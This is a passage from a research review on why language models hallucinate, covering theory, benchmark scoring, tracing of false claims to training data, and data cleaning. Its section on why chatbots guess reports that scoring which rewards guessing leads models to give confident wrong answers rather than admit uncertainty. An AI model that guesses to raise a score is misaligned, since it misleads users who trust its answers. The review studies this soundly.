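Another possible cause is that citations repeat the same details in much the same order, with the authors before the title. In the biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li's model went through its biographies hundreds of times and still could not answer questions about them, which shows that repetition without variety can leave a model unable to answer questions about a fact. A question that gives the title and asks for the author also reverses the usual order. These studies did not test citations directly, but if this explanation is right, varied sentences about each publication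 would help more than further copies of its reference.

### True sentences that lead to a false one

Sometimes a model has learned a fact, but other words in the question pull it towards a different answer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains hallucination through the associations between parts of a prompt and possible outputs. If a false answer and a true one are about equally common overall, the model will tend to give the false one when

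total association with the false answer > total association with the true answer

where the totals include every relevant part of the prompt. Often a single phrase dominates. In one example, GPT-4o relied on a short phrase that was more common in its training data than the full combination of words in the question. If no part of the prompt has a strong association with either answer, the model has little to go on and may simply make something up.

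A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an error-free corpus states once that Anna Keller, a violinist in a Vienna orchestra, was born in Graz. It also contains many sentences about her colleagues, half of whom were born in Vienna. Suppose too that Graz and Vienna are each the answer to 5% of all questions about birthplaces. The orchestra's name then raises the probability of "Vienna" from 5% to 50%.

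Without Keller's name, "Vienna" is ten times as likely as "Graz". If the model had fully learned the sentence about her, her name would make "Graz" twenty times as likely, and the model would answer correctly. But models learn rare facts slowly. If her name makes "Graz" only three times as likely, "Vienna" is still favored by ten to three, and the model gives Vienna as her birthplace, although every sentence in its training data is true.

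More sentences about Keller, in more wordings, would strengthen the link between her name and Graz. The data contain no errors to correct. Removing some of the sentences about her colleagues would weaken the model's tendency to answer Vienna, but only by discarding accurate information.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this kind of failure inference misalignment. In their example, a model asked whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi did *not* formulate special relativity may answer "Einstein" because the corpus connects him with special relativity so often. In their theory, the odds of the wrong answer depend mainly on how much more common the misleading association was in pretraining than the correct one.

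However, the theory assumes that the details of the prompt don't change the relative odds of the two candidates. Its conclusion depends largely on that assumption, because a model that ignores the decisive detail will fall back on whichever candidate was more common. It would be more useful to know how often real models behave this way.

Hu and colleagues built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described someone who could be either scientist, then added a fact that ruled one out. They tested four families of models without web search, first with only the names and then with profiles of both scientists in the prompt. They also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model had the information it needed.

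| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model got both separate questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
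| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

Between a third and four-fifths of the errors happened when the model could answer both separate questions. Missing knowledge still mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong on 6.3% of the questions where it got both separate answers right and on 37.2% of the rest. Gemini's low error rates deserve some caution because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to help write the questions.

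The results are good evidence that models fail to use facts they can recall, but weaker evidence that common associations cause this. Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple bias toward famous names should produce more. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues think the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a scientist and a particular award or institution, but they could not check this without access to the models' training data.

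They also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the prompt states everything the model needs. These resemble a question they quote about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there. On their own questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model. Removing false statements from the corpus would hardly reduce these errors, since it is true that people usually walk 50 metres.

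Hu and colleagues' theory suggests that adding training text that discusses the competing facts together might help. A model that had read comparisons of Einstein and Fermi could learn which details distinguish them. Hu and colleagues did not train any models, so this remains untested. Supplying the profiles in the prompt, however, nearly eliminated the errors about scientists.

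## Whether the proof applies to models that can decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues' theorem concerns base models, while most people use chatbots that have gone through post-training and can say "I don't know". The theorem still holds for these chatbots, but frequent abstention raises δ, the miscalibration that the formula subtracts, and can lower the minimum error rate that the theorem guarantees to zero.

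Kalai and colleagues agree. They write in *Nature* that aligned models, which behave as their developers intend after post-training, "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Santosh Vempala, who presented the work in December 2025, said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

They nevertheless argue that removing errors from the corpus and adding abstentions to it would not resolve most hallucinations. The two claims are compatible because they concern different stages of training. The abstentions in a corpus show what its writers didn't know, which differs from what the model doesn't know. In post-training, a developer can find questions the model gets wrong and train it to abstain on those. Gekhman and colleagues did something similar when they replaced answers the model didn't know with "I don't know".

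"Poorly calibrated" here means only that the model abstains more often than real writers do. It can still be a good judge of what it knows. Vempala proposes a different standard, behavioral calibration, under which a model answers only if its chance of being right is above a chosen threshold. Meeting this standard can be easier than knowing the answers. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out which questions it can answer.

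### What a model gives up to avoid falsehoods

A model can easily avoid falsehoods by saying almost nothing. Avoiding them while still saying a wide range of new things is harder, and several groups of theorists have studied whether true examples alone are enough to make this possible.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an opponent and a learner. The opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates that the learner can consult. It then reveals the language's strings one by one. After each string, the learner must produce a new one from the same language, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded. If we treat the strings as statements and the language as the set of true statements, the learner is training on an endless, error-free corpus.

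Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner in this position often can't identify the right candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still produce valid strings. For any list of candidates, even an infinite one, their method eventually stops making mistakes.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how both results can be true. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and the true ones are either all whole numbers or all those from some starting point upwards. The learner has seen 4, −1, 7 and −3. It can't tell whether −4 is true, because the sequence might start at −3. But 8 is true under every candidate that fits the data, so the learner will never be wrong if it always names a number larger than any it has seen. It will also never name a number below −3, even if all of them are true.

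Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same problem in their general method. Early on, it generates strings too freely and some are invalid. Later, its strings are valid but come from an ever smaller part of the language. They left open whether a learner could do better.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most collections of candidates it can't. They say that a model has breadth if, as its training data grow, it becomes able to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. Their result covers any model that writes one token at a time, which includes today's language models, and any collection in which the learner can't identify the right candidate. The argument is roughly as follows:

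1. Suppose that a model had breadth and never produced anything invalid.
2. The strings it could produce would then be exactly the valid ones that it had not seen.
3. We could check whether any new string was valid by checking whether the model could produce it.
4. With that check and the training data, a learner could work out which candidate was the right one, which is impossible for these collections.

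In this setting, true examples alone don't show the learner which statements are false. Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that a learner given examples of invalid strings, marked as invalid, can have breadth without errors for any countable list of candidates. They suggest that post-training feedback provides this kind of information. An error-free corpus could provide some of it too, since a sentence reporting that a claim is false is itself true. But it is doubtful that ordinary pretraining would make good use of such sentences, given Penman's evidence that models can learn a claim while ignoring the label that calls it fictional.

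Breadth in this sense requires a model to be able to state every truth, which is far more than a chatbot needs to do. A chatbot that never mentions most private people's birthdays lacks breadth, but its users lose nothing if it has no way of knowing them. Kalavasis and colleagues also don't count errors that come from false training data as hallucinations, so we can't use their result to estimate how common copied falsehoods are.

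Later work shows that whether a model can cover more of a language by making errors depends on the setting. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for some collections, a model allowed unlimited errors covers no more of the language than one that never errs. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) ranks the valid strings by importance and requires a model to produce the important ones soon enough. In this setting, a model can achieve breadth by producing some invalid output, and it can keep the amount small but can't eliminate it.

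### What a model needs to know besides true examples

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) set a weaker goal than breadth. Their learner has to choose from a fixed set of models, much as a developer chooses among the possible parameter settings of one neural network. It only has to choose a model that states few falsehoods, provided the set contains one. This can be impossible even when all the training data is true.

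Their proof uses just two models. Imagine every statement as a point on a line from 0 to 1. One model makes statements only from the left half and the other only from the right half. There are two possible worlds:

- In one world, every statement on the left is true, and so is a finite scatter of statements on the right.
- In the other, every statement on the right is true, and so is a finite scatter of statements on the left.

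The training data are all true, and half come from each side. If there are enough scattered statements, the data probably never repeat one, and then the two worlds produce data that look the same. The learner therefore has no good basis for choosing between the models. In at least one of the worlds it will choose the wrong model more than a third of the time, and nearly all of that model's output is false. Collecting more data doesn't help, because for any amount of data, the scattered statements can be numerous enough that the two worlds still look the same.

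This learner cannot abstain. If the set included a third model that always answered "I don't know", and we counted that answer as valid, the learner could pick that model and never state a falsehood. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a chatbot that avoids falsehoods by declining to answer. It does show that a developer can't tell which of two models that do answer is more truthful just by checking them against true text.

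Wu and colleagues also show what would help. Suppose that the learner may build any model it likes and knows in advance that the set of true statements belongs to some limited family. It can then rule out every member of the family that conflicts with the data, and choose the most informative model that would rarely be wrong under any of those left. With enough data, this model is as informative as the source of the data and errs at a rate below any chosen ε. Apart from a constant factor, it needs at most

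n = (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where δ is now the acceptable chance that the method fails. The number d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of statements for which the family allows every combination of true and false.

In the example with whole numbers, d is 1, because whenever a number is true, every larger number is too, so no two numbers can be true or false in every combination. The result of Kalavasis and colleagues still rules out perfect breadth with no errors in this example, but a learner allowed a tiny error rate can match its source after a modest amount of data. For birthdays, d is at least the number of people, because the statements "Anna was born on 1 January", "Ben was born on 1 January" and so on could be true in any combination. The amount of data in the formula therefore grows with every person added. Prior knowledge makes up for missing data only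 when the facts have some pattern.

Xu and colleagues proved that, for some sets of correct answers, every language model will give wrong answers to infinitely many inputs, whatever its training data. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this proof but point out that infinitely many inputs can together have a very small probability. For example, if we toss a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many possible sequences take more than 20 tosses, yet the chance of getting one of them is about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough data containing only acceptable answers, a suitable training method can bring the probability of a wrong answer as close to zero as we like.

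The proof uses a rote memorizer, which stores every question with its answer and gives an empty reply to any question it has not seen. This works once the data contain nearly every question that people are likely to ask. For questions of up to 20 characters in an alphabet of 27, the formula for the number of examples needed includes the factor 27²¹, or about 10³⁰. The largest corpora today have something like 10¹³ tokens. Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that real models need this much data, because real language has patterns that their proof deliberately ignores.

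Their result is therefore mostly about how much the data cover. They note that the argument works even if the data contain errors, as long as the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. The result is also compatible with Kalai and Vempala's minimum, which comes from facts that a finite corpus leaves out. If we counted the memorizer's empty reply as an abstention, the memorizer would never give a wrong answer, however little training data it had.

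### Why chatbots guess

Chatbots could avoid falsehoods by abstaining, but they often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing.

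Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A indicates when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher score when a correct answer earns one point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn zero.

To find out how common this scoring is, they examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards. Only WildBench, in which language models grade answers to real users' requests, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair response with some flaws, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. A made-up answer could therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know".

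An old remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and 9 points raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues would also state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, so that a model could guess only when guessing is harmless. They admit that real users rarely specify how confident they want a model to be.

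Kalai and colleagues have only indirect evidence that scoring that rewards guessing causes hallucination. They argue that developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods, which is plausible, and that a developer who reduces hallucination often loses accuracy. But developers can accept that loss. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declines to answer so often that it scores lower for accuracy than the older o4-mini on one well-known test. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination has fallen substantially since early models, even though most of the popular tests they examined still reward guessing.

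### Changing the error rate without changing the data

GPT-5-mini did worse on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. One is about the years when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the questions twice, first with no added instruction and then with one telling them that only fully correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

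| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it is wrong more than three times as often. If a point is deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2.

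When told to guess, the two models performed almost the same, so they probably know about equally many of the answers. GPT-5-mini had also chosen well which questions to decline. The instruction raised the share of questions it answered from 36.8% to 98.5%. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the added answers were correct, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction.

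GPT-5-mini's two rows come from the same model, trained on the same data, but an instruction raised its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. A chatbot's measured falsehood rate therefore depends on how readily it guesses as well as on what it learned.

The exact rates also depend on how the test is run. In OpenAI's earlier figures for the same comparison, which Kalai and colleagues give in the company's article, GPT-5-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The corresponding rates for o4-mini were 24%, 75% and 1%. The pattern is the same in both sets of figures, but GPT-5-mini's abstention rate differs by 11 points between them.

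Some doubt remains about how much the training of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini differed, which complicates comparing them. Kalai and colleagues avoided that problem in another experiment, run in February 2026 on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained.

The table shows each model's results before and after this check. The rates of wrong answers and abstentions are differences between published scores, so they could be off by about a point.

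| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | No answer, normally | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check lowered GPT-5's share of right answers by 7 points and its share of wrong answers by 30 points. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from GPT-5, Gemini and Grok, and about a third of Claude's, without correcting any training data or retraining a model.

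The check works because a model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time, as DeepSeek did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai. It would be much less effective against popular myths, because a model that has learned a myth from many sources will probably repeat it. The wrong answers that disappeared were therefore more likely to be fabrications or weak memories than copied falsehoods. The check can't separate these cleanly, however, because a model whose sources disagree could also change its answer between attempts, and a model can misremember something the same way twice.

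Stating the scoring rule in the question also helped, but less. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 and Grok 4 that abstaining would earn half as much credit as a right answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. These scores count a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0, which gives a model the same incentive to abstain as the half-credit rule. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by refusing every question. The models nearly always abstained more often as the penalty rose, but they were still far too confident. Changing how leaderboards score answers would not fix this by itself, because developers would also have to train models to judge their own reliability better.

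### Error rates of newer models

Newer models have since replaced these four. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis, but was confidently wrong on nearly nine in ten questions beyond its knowledge. If those are the questions it failed to get right, GPT-5.5 answered somewhat under 39% of the whole test wrongly and declined about 5%. This is a second-hand report, so the split is less certain than the SimpleQA results. But it illustrates Kalai and colleagues' argument well, since a model can set an accuracy record while rarely declining to answer.

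The website describes this outcome as structurally inevitable, which Kalai and colleagues deny, since a chatbot can decline to answer.

These rates are much higher than the 0.98% and 1.7% that SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The company measured unsupported or fabricated claims in answers to requests for information, whereas SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure details that even leading models often don't know. A test's error rate depends heavily on how many of its questions are hard and whether it counts answers or individual claims. None of these figures measures how often models make errors in everyday use.

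A model with web search can look up a fact that its training data never stated. Kalai and colleagues say that some models now reach nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA. The best of the four models in their own test got 71%, so the higher scores presumably come from models that can search. On questions like these, search can prevent fabrications that cleaning the training data could not.

Search doesn't remove the need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, so a model still has to detect when a search has failed. A model that relies on the first page it finds can also repeat that page's mistakes, even if every statement in its training data was true.

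## How many false claims can be traced to false sources

An error rate shows how often a model is wrong, but not what share of its errors comes from false text. One way to estimate that share is to search the training data for the model's false claims. Ravichander and colleagues did this in *HALoGEN*, and their results vary too much between tasks for a single figure to describe them.

Researchers gave 10,923 prompts to 14 models and collected about 150,000 responses. The nine tasks included writing Python programs, summarising news articles, writing biographies and finding references for false claims. Programs or other language models checked the claims in the responses against sources such as PyPI, the public index of Python packages. GPT-4 invented 4% of the packages it used, and 86% of its claims were false in a task that required yes-or-no answers with justifications.

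The researchers then searched public text collections for samples of the false claims from five kinds of task. They rarely knew what a model had been trained on. Of the eight models whose packages they traced, only OLMo has public training data, a corpus called Dolma. For Meta's Llama models they searched C4, a public collection of web pages, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web text used to train GPT-2.

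### Three classes of error

Ravichander and colleagues sort false claims by what the search finds:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data.
- **Type B:** an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a statement there out of context.
- **Type C:** neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one was there.

Type A roughly corresponds to misrecall and Type C to fabrication. Type B is broader than copied falsehood because it includes some true statements. A claim can belong to both A and B.

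The tests for a match differed by task:

| Task | False claims examined | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software packages | 367 invented names, counted separately for each of eight models | The name anywhere in the corpus | Found 38–72% of names, depending on the model |
| Meetings between historical figures | 100 from each of three models | Both people's names in one document | Rarely found |
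| Senators' education | Answers to 500 questions, from six models | The correct college in a Wikipedia article, or the wrong one in a sample of ten documents | Correct college commonly present for Llama models |
| Summaries | 100 from the better models, then 50 from OLMo | Support for facts that OLMo had added | None found |
| Simplified text | 49 with a term that could be checked | The term anywhere in the corpus | Found 65% of terms |

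Invented package names are the strongest evidence that models copy falsehoods. Across all eight models, the search found 176 of 367 invented names, or 48%. It found 28 of OLMo's 73, 13 of GPT-4's 25 and 21 of the larger Llama 3 model's 29. The last rate is 72%, but with so few names the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 85%.

The historical task asked about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap. OLMo accepted the false premise in 1,256 of 1,500 prompts, and GPT-4 in only three. The test for Type B required only that a document mention both people, even if it didn't describe a meeting. The test still rarely found a match, which is strong evidence that the models made the meetings up.

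In the senator task, each question asked whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always no, so a model that said yes had to name a senator who did not meet both conditions.

Most errors in summaries did not come from the training data. In the sample of 100 errors, 83 came from misreading the article in the prompt, and 17 added something from outside it. OLMo produced 11 of those 17. The researchers examined 50 more of OLMo's errors and found that 46% added outside facts. They searched ten relevant documents for each checkable fact, but found no support for any of them.

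Averaging these results into one figure for all hallucinations would be a mistake. The benchmark counted 16,962 of GPT-4's claims as hallucinations, and only 82 of them (about 0.5%) were package names, the category that gives the most support to copying. The researchers traced none of the 3,042 hallucinations in biographies or the 9,198 in the two tasks about counting or listing things.

### Why a match is weak evidence of copying

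Some package names in the study, such as my_class, your_module and container, are so generic that finding them in web text is weak evidence that a model learned to misuse them there. Programmers use these names as placeholders or for parts of their own code, so any large collection of web text probably contains them. The search of simplified text has the same problem, because it looked for single terms rather than the false claims that contained them.

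Other names may not be errors. One of Ravichander and colleagues' examples is rest_framework, the correct name for importing a popular web programming tool. Developers install the tool as djangorestframework, so a check that looks for rest_framework in the package index counts correct code as a hallucination.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found this mistake in his own earlier work. He had listed 127 package names as invented by all of five recent models, but 26 were correct import statements. After he checked names against the live package indexes, every model's error rate fell by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a similar problem with modules that come with Python had inflated earlier estimates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Ravichander and colleagues avoided the second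 problem by also checking Python's official list of modules.

The package search also can't distinguish Type A from Type C, because an invented package, unlike a false birthplace, often has no single correct alternative to look for. The results therefore don't show how many of the unmatched names were misrecalls.

For senators, the search may have missed some false sources. If 1% of the documents that mention a senator and the wrong college stated the false claim, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them less than 10% of the time. The search would then usually find no false source, even if the corpus contained hundreds.

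Even a genuine match doesn't show that the matching text caused the error. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a model that was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and the model's training data probably included that fact. The phrase "computer scientist" was about eight times as strongly associated with the ACM as with the Academy, measured as the number of texts containing both phrases divided by the number containing either. Many accurate documents probably mention Adve and the ACM together, so a search for both names would find a match even if no document made the false claim.

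*OLMoTrace* (2025) removes the uncertainty about which corpus to search, because it searches the full training data of OLMo models, which runs to trillions of tokens. The tool finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and that data, and displays the documents that contain them. A match shows where the model may have learned a phrase, but the model could have produced the phrase without that document.

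Researchers can test whether false training data causes errors by planting it themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on 900 clean examples and 100 false ones, which replaced silver with sodium and Canada with Korea. The models then repeated these errors when answering related questions. The experiment shows that models can copy falsehoods, but not what share of ordinary errors are copies, because one example in ten was false and the errors concentrated on two topics. Ravichander and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

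### Falsehoods that models learn from themselves

A search of pretraining text also misses anything a model learns later. Developers often use reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, to teach models to reason at length. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. A model could state that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and still earn a reward for naming Everest as the highest mountain. Training then makes the whole response more likely, including the false statement.

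Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models remember their own false statements. They trained six open models on factual questions and extracted false claims from the reasoning behind correct answers. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in that reasoning contained a false claim, depending on the model and the questions.

The researchers turned each false claim into a multiple-choice question and tested later versions of the model. On average, the models chose the false claim 4.83 percentage points more often after training rewarded it. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. Retracting the claim made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain on it.

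The effect is modest, and choosing a falsehood from a list isn't the same as stating it unprompted, but the models also assigned a higher probability to the false statements. An error of this kind copies something the model once wrote, so a search of the pretraining corpus would usually classify it as A or C. Correcting that corpus would not remove the false text, although a better-informed model might write less of it.

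### Later estimates

Ravichander and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. Churilov asked five models from late 2025 and early 2026 to write 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the best commercial models of 2024, so newer models still make this kind of error.

Churilov did not search the models' training data, but he cites an earlier study of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues, in which 81% of the distinct invented package names each came from only one model. This suggests that models did not copy most of the names from widely read web pages, though one model may have memorized an obscure page that the others did not. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are more likely to have been copied, though several models could also produce the same obvious name independently.

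Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, assign shares differently, by testing whether a model has stored the facts it gets wrong. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the detail being tested and asked it to supply that detail. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse, and required the model to get all four right in most of its attempts.

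GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they could not recall 26–34% of the facts, and with reasoning they still could not recall 11–12%. Failures to recall stored facts accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and an even larger share of stronger models' errors. This fits the senator results, in which models often answered wrongly even though the corpus contained the right answer.

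The 70% figure is not an estimate of the Type A share for chatbots in general. Developers usually train on Wikipedia, so the corpus probably stated nearly every fact in the test. Even a fact that the model failed to store would then count as misrecall, so the test could find few fabrications. It also had no check for false sources. If a model had learned both a fact and a popular myth about it, and answered with the myth, the answer would count as a failure of recall.

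### Why the traced share is not the removable share

Suppose that a search could find every relevant statement in a corpus, and that someone used it to trace 100 false claims. The numbers in this example are invented:

| What the corpus contains | False claims | Rest on true text taken out of context | Rest on false text | Could go if the false text is deleted | Could go if it is replaced with the truth |
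|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct fact | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a source for the false claim | 20 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 8 | 22 | 8 | 22 |

At most 30 of the 100 claims can be traced to a source. Eight of those come from true statements that accurate data would still include, so at most 22 come from false text.

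What happens to those 22 depends on how the developer cleans the corpus. Deleting the false text leaves the model with no information about 14 of them, so it has to guess or abstain. Deletion can therefore remove at most eight of the 100 false claims, unless the model guesses correctly or post-training has taught it to decline such questions.

Replacing the false text with the truth could remove up to 22 errors, but probably fewer, because some of the matching text will not have caused the error and the model may misrecall the corrected fact. If the false text caused 80% of these errors and the model recalled the corrections three-quarters of the time, the replacement would remove about 13. That is less than half the benefit one would expect from a search that found 30 sources.

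Real searches could also undercount the errors that come from false sources, because they may miss a falsehood that the corpus implies or expresses in different words. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for facts in general. If a search traces only a small share of errors to false sources, that therefore doesn't prove that few errors come from them, especially when researchers search a substitute for the real corpus.

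### How the answer depends on what people ask

The share of false claims copied from false sources also depends on the questions a model is asked. It should be high for questions about popular misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA, and low for questions about obscure details, such as a private person's birthday.

*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that, on questions answered without a source text, a model hallucinated less on average when the prompt's phrases were more common in its training data. People who ask about well-covered subjects should therefore see fewer errors, and fewer of those errors should come from gaps in the data. Calderon and colleagues found that models also had more trouble recalling stored facts from obscure pages. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia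 pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed fifth, so questions about obscure subjects lead to more misrecall as well as more fabrication.

Another invented example shows how much the mix can matter. Suppose that a chatbot answers 10% of questions about popular misconceptions wrongly, and that 80% of those errors are copies. It answers 40% of questions about obscure facts wrongly, but only 10% of those errors are copies. For every 1,000 questions:

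| Questions about misconceptions | Questions about obscure facts | False answers | Copied false answers | Copied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 130 | 76 | 58% |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 60 | 24% |
| 100 | 900 | 370 | 44 | 12% |

The model and its training data are the same in every row, so the differences come from the test questions. False sources would appear to cause most of the model's errors in a test mainly about myths, but very few in a test about obscure facts.

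*HALoGEN* has its own mix of prompts. Its historical prompts ask about meetings that never happened, which few documents would describe, while its programming questions come from Stack Overflow, where people post code that often works only in their own projects. A figure for ordinary use would require a representative sample of real conversations and a search of the model's full training data. The companies that run the most popular chatbots have access to both, but outside researchers usually don't. They can, however, search the training data of an open model such as OLMo.

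## What cleaning the training data has achieved

To find out whether false text causes a model's errors, researchers have to change the training data, retrain the model and count the remaining errors. Several groups have done this for narrow tasks, such as describing a restaurant from a list of its features, and cleaning often cut errors by more than half. There is much less evidence about general-purpose models. Some developers have trained them on carefully chosen or machine-written text, but mainly to improve their reasoning, and they seldom report how often the models state falsehoods.

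### Restaurant descriptions

The E2E dataset pairs lists of facts about restaurants, such as name, area and price range, with descriptions written by paid online workers. Models trained on these pairs learn to turn a new list into a description. In up to 40% of the examples, the workers left facts out or added facts that weren't on the list.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, cleaned the dataset with a program that found the facts in each description and corrected the accompanying list to match. For example, one worker had put a coffee shop called Cotto in the city centre while the list put it by the river, so the program changed the list. In a sample of 200 cleaned examples, 39 still contained a mistake.

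The researchers then trained two small neural systems, TGen and SC-LSTM, on the original and cleaned data. They counted every fact that a system added, left out or got wrong, and divided the total by the number of facts in the lists.

| System | All errors, original data | All errors, cleaned data | Added or wrong facts, original data | Added or wrong facts, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen, basic version | 15.94% | 0.97% | 0.17% | 0.41% |
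| TGen, picking the best of several drafts | 4.27% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| SC-LSTM | 31.51% | 29.37% | 12.58% | 11.97% |

Cleaning the training data removed 94% of the errors made by the basic version of TGen and 97% of those made by the version that picked among drafts. But nearly all of these errors were omissions, and leaving out a price range doesn't make a description false. TGen rarely made false statements even with the original data, and the basic version made slightly more of them after cleaning. SC-LSTM, which made many false statements, hardly improved. The experiment is good evidence that cleaner data make a system follow its input more closely, but weak evidence that they stop it asserting falsehoods.

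Some of the improvement may have come from added variety rather than accuracy, because correcting the lists raised the number of different lists in the training data from 4,862 to 8,362. Dušek and colleagues think accuracy was the main cause, but they left properly separating the two effects to later work.

### Conversations based on a source

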